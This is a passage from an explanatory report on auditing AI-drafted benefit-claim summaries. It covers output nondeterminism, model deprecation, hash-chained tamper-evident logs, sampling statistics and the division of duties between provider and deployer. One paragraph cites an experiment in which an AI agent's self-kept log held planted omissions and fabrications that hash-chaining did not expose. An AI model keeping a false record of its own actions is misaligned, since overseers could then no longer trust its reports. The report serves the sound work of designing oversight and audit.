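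The agency should publish error statistics alongside the entry, including the share of drafts with a wrong fact, the share with an omission, and how often reviewers corrected each kind of error. It should also report how many people disputed a fact and how many succeeded. Each figure needs a date, a sample size, and a breakdown for groups who may face more errors, such as claimants who used an interpreter.

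A deployer can publish all this even if its provider discloses little. Many providers do disclose little, and Smith and Luka report that companies' average score in Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025.

### Why the agency must save the draft

The agency may be unable to reproduce the draft. A language model's temperature setting controls how much chance affects its choice of tokens. Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token, the same prompt often produces different text on shared servers.

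Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces differences between a model's responses to the same prompt mainly to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a total can depend slightly on the order of addition. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change that order. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and that choice affects the rest of the text.

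The lab asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated a range of prompts on two small models. At temperature zero, the number of different texts was about 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini (roughly seven in 30) and 9% for a Llama model running locally. Slightly rewording the prompts raised these figures to 57% and 27%, which is one reason to store the exact instructions. Nicholson compared words rather than meanings, so many of the differences may be harmless. However, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) cites research that found that the final answers varied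 too.

Thinking Machines Lab's software, which always adds the numbers in the same order, made all 1,000 answers identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, it took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. An agency that runs its own model might accept that delay, but it would also have to keep the same hardware and software versions, because changing either can change the rounding.

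The model may also change or disappear. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may release a new version under the same name without announcing it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that in July 2026 the company gave six months' notice that it would withdraw some audio and transcription models. If such notice came on the day of a decision, a tribunal hearing an appeal eight months later could not rerun the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that requests to retired models fail.

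Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, the numbers that define how a model behaves. It says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it retires models because keeping them publicly available is costly and complex. Preserved weights make later testing possible, but the commitment to keep them does not oblige Anthropic to run them for a tribunal.

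An agency could negotiate continued access to the model in its contract, or use a model with public weights and keep a copy. Auditors could then test how often the model drops qualifiers, but they would still need the saved draft to see what the model wrote about this claimant on 2 March.

### How tamper-evident logs work

The agency that keeps the decision record is also a party to the appeal. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that a log is inadequate in this situation if its integrity depends on trusting its operator. A tamper-evident log lets outsiders detect later changes without trusting the agency.

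The method uses hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string. The hash of each log entry covers the entry's content and the previous entry's hash:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, content of entry *n*)

If someone later deletes "on a good day" from entry 3, the entry no longer matches its hash. Recalculating that hash breaks the link to entry 4, so they would also have to recalculate every later hash in the log.

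An agency that controls the whole log could rewrite it and recalculate every hash. To make this detectable, the agency has to regularly deposit the latest hash with an outside body, such as a court service or a timestamping company. A rewritten log would not match the deposited hash. Someone could still delete entries made since the last deposit, so the deposits need to be frequent.

Large logs arrange the hashes in a tree, which lets an auditor check one entry without downloading the rest. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design that needs only 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

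A log that no one has tampered with can still be false or incomplete. A caseworker might tick "checked against the recording" without playing the recording, or the agency might never log a decision at all.

Zhao proves the point about missing entries by comparing two possible histories. In one, every action followed the policy and was logged. In the other, somebody also broke the policy and left that action out of the log. The log is the same in both, so nobody can tell from it which history is true. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that an AI agent's software kept about itself. Hash-chaining that log exposed none of them, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28.

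The benefit agency may already have an independent record of its decisions, because the company that prints its decision letters has its own list of them. An auditor can match that list against the decision records. A letter without a record means that the agency failed to log a decision. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a stricter design that releases a decision only after the system has stored its record, so the agency could not send a letter before then. A broken log would stop all decisions, so the agency would need a backup.

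### How to check that the review is real

An auditor cannot test an agency's statement that "a caseworker checks every summary" because it is too vague. By Zhao's method, the agency has to specify the policy, the period and actions covered, the records that would settle the claim, who writes those records, and how the auditor will decide. A testable version would be "In March, as policy version 3 requires, a caseworker played the linked passage before approving any fact that counted against a claimant." The auditor would compare the approvals with a playback log kept by another team.

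If the playback log is complete, one approval without playback would disprove this claim. Confirming it is harder because the auditor needs records of every approval and every playback. If the agency has lost one afternoon's playback log, the auditor should report those cases as undecidable rather than as violations. Even if every approval had a matching playback, that would not show that the caseworkers listened. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) similarly notes that logging can support oversight but does not by itself satisfy a duty to provide oversight.

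Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest measuring oversight by review time and by how often reviewers override the model. Both are easy to collect but, like edit rates, they don't show whether the drafts were good or the review was careless. They are more useful for spotting changes. If one caseworker's edit rate falls from 12% to 1% in a month while everyone else's stays the same, a manager should find out why.

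To measure quality, an auditor has to take a random sample of files and compare both the draft and the approved summary with the recording. Here are invented results for 400 files:

| | Correct after review | Wrong after review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft correct | 356 | 4 | 360 |
| Draft wrong | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 380 | 20 | 400 |

Reviewers corrected 24 of the 40 wrong drafts (60%) and introduced errors into 4 of the 360 correct ones, so 5% of the approved summaries were wrong. The edit rate could not have shown this error rate. Those 28 changes alone would make the edit rate 7%, and it could be much higher if reviewers also made harmless wording changes.

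The catch rate here is based on only 40 wrong drafts, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, about 45% to 74%. Planting errors would narrow it with less work than checking more random drafts, because the auditor already knows where the planted errors are. If reviewers found 120 of 200 planted errors, the interval would be about 53% to 67%. But planted errors are a fair test only if they resemble real ones, so the auditor can use the random sample to choose which kinds to plant. Many should be omitted qualifiers, and reviewers should not know when to expect them.

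### What a sample can show

The Home Office's specialists failed 45 of the 203 asylum summaries they checked, or 22.2%. If those were a random sample, another sample of the same size would probably give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much such figures typically vary:

√(0.222 × 0.778 / 203) ≈ 0.029

The estimate plus or minus about two standard errors gives a rough 95% interval of 16% to 28%. The Wilson formula, which is more accurate for proportions, gives 17% to 28%. If auditors repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

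The width of the interval depends on how many files the specialists checked and very little on how many exist, so a random sample of 203 is almost as informative about 70,000 summaries as about 5,000. Choosing the summaries at random matters more than checking a large share of them, because no formula can correct for the bias introduced when a manager picks easy files.

A small sample provides much weaker evidence about particular groups within it. Suppose 20 of the 203 applicants spoke the same language, and 4 of their summaries failed. The interval for that group's failure rate would run from about 8% to 42%, which is too wide to show whether the tool served them better or worse than everyone else.

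A system may still make failures even if a sample contains none. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of finding no failures in 300 random files is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. A clean sample of 300 is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 1%, or 700 faulty summaries in 70,000. This rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

### Dividing the work between provider and deployer

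Chaturvedi and colleagues assign accountability for each of the four layers in their framework, LAAF. The model's provider is responsible for the model and its documentation. The application's developer and the deployer are responsible for the software built around the model. The deployer and its professionals are responsible for human review, and the deployer is responsible for audits and redress.

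One view is that accountability most often fails between the deployer and the model's provider, because the deployer cannot give the provider orders. It can only choose another model, rely on the provider's legal duties or negotiate terms. A benefit agency should therefore get the provider's tasks written into the contract before it buys.

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Identifies it exactly and announces changes | Records it with each draft and retests after a change |
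| Instructions | Discloses any that it adds | Approves them and stores the full text |
| Accuracy | Reports omissions separately from false statements | Tests the tool on its own interviews |
| Review | Supplies source links, omission checks and an edit trail | Gives reviewers time, training and authority |
| Records | Lets the deployer export drafts and logs | Keeps them until the time for appeals has passed |
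| Errors | Fixes recurring faults and warns other customers | Corrects affected decisions and reports the fault |
| Challenges | Answers the forum's technical questions | Answers to the affected person and the forum for the decision |

### Objections to disclosure

A detailed decision record contains sensitive information about the claimant, and some about the caseworker and the provider. Tiered access can limit who sees it:

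| Person | Access |
|---|---|
| Claimant | Her recording, the draft, the edits, the approved facts, the rule and the reasons |
| Caseworker | Everything needed to review the cases assigned to them |
| Tribunal | The full record of the case before it, including the instructions and the caseworker's workload |
| Auditor or regulator | Full records for a sample of cases, and the provider's test results |
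| Public | The register entry and statistics, without details of individual cases |

The system should also log each time someone opens a record, as Ojewale and colleagues suggest for exported evidence.

Privacy law may require the agency to delete personal data eventually, but a tamper-evident log is meant to last. *Mandato* (2026) handles this by putting a hash in the log in place of sensitive details. The agency can keep the details elsewhere and disclose them later if necessary. Once it deletes them, a tribunal cannot recover them from the hash, so the agency has to keep them until the time for appeals has passed.

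Hashes can also reveal the data they are meant to hide. Sachan and colleagues put hashes of the expert's ID and computer address on a blockchain, a shared record designed to be permanent. If the ID is a short staff number, anyone could recover it by hashing every possible number until one matched, unless the system adds a secret random value before hashing.

Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to disclosing what the claimant needs. Her words, the summary of them and the agency's rule do not belong to the provider. The prompt might, but a tribunal could read it in confidence. For other confidential documents, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the company publish a signed reference to each one and a hash of it. An auditor who later sees the document can confirm that nobody has changed it.

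The main burden is likely to be staff time. Playing a forty-minute recording for each file in a 400-file audit would take about 267 hours, or seven weeks' work for one person. In an agency that handles 20,000 claims a year, that is only 48 seconds per claim. Sending every claimant the facts and dealing with the replies would take more time, so the agency could begin with the claims it expects to refuse.

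Disclosure can also invite gaming. A claimant who learns that the rule concerns most days might exaggerate how often she has trouble walking. But people are entitled to know the rules for a benefit, and the caseworker can weigh a new statement against the recording and the medical evidence. An agency has a better case for keeping its fraud checks confidential. Caseworkers will also make pointless edits if managers set a target number, so managers should instead use random samples and planted errors to judge how well caseworkers review.

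Finally, too much information can hide the part that matters. A claimant who receives a forty-page record may never find the sentence about her walking. The letter should therefore begin with the facts that count against her and tell her how to get the rest of the record.

### How much of this have researchers tested?

Sachan and colleagues tested parts of their 2025 framework for business loans. They compared five models using 8,400 short financial reports, and three experts judged decisions and explanations for 70 cases over three rounds. To test the log, they altered between 2% and 18% of the stored files and measured how long two blockchain systems took to audit them. As printed, their formula detects tampering only if both stored copies of a file have changed, but an auditor would want to know if either had changed.

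They did not test whether the records helped anyone resolve a dispute, and their framework gives loan applicants no way to correct a factual error. It also sends outputs to an expert only when the model is uncertain, so a confident output that leaves out an important fact could escape review.

Ojewale and colleagues have released working software that records training, deployment and approval events in a hash chain. The software shows that developers can add such a log with few code changes, but the bank and the health system in their examples are hypothetical. They caution that an audit trail shows the order of events without proving that one caused another.

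LAAF, from August 2026, is broader because it includes redress for affected people. Chaturvedi and colleagues based it on 122 studies and describe it as an unvalidated synthesis. It is the only framework in their comparison to meet all seven criteria, but they chose the criteria and scored the frameworks themselves. They also treat the EU's high-risk duties as having applied since 2 August 2026, although the July amendment had postponed them.

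Their review found that the most mature tools, such as logging, are close to the model, and that researchers have studied human oversight mostly in simulations. They know of no established way to measure whether human review meaningfully changes outputs. They also accept that an organisation could meet the requirements of every layer and still be unaccountable if people object to the rule itself. If a claimant thinks two good days a week should not matter, a perfect record would show only that the agency had applied the rule correctly.

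Zhao supports the method with mathematical proofs and an invented case about emails. Zhao proposes testing it by planting known violations in a complete set of records, removing some of the records and counting how often the method gives the right verdict, including "undecidable". A benefit agency could adapt this test by taking records of closed claims with known errors, removing the draft from some and the playback log from others, and counting how often tribunal members could still work out who had made the mistake.
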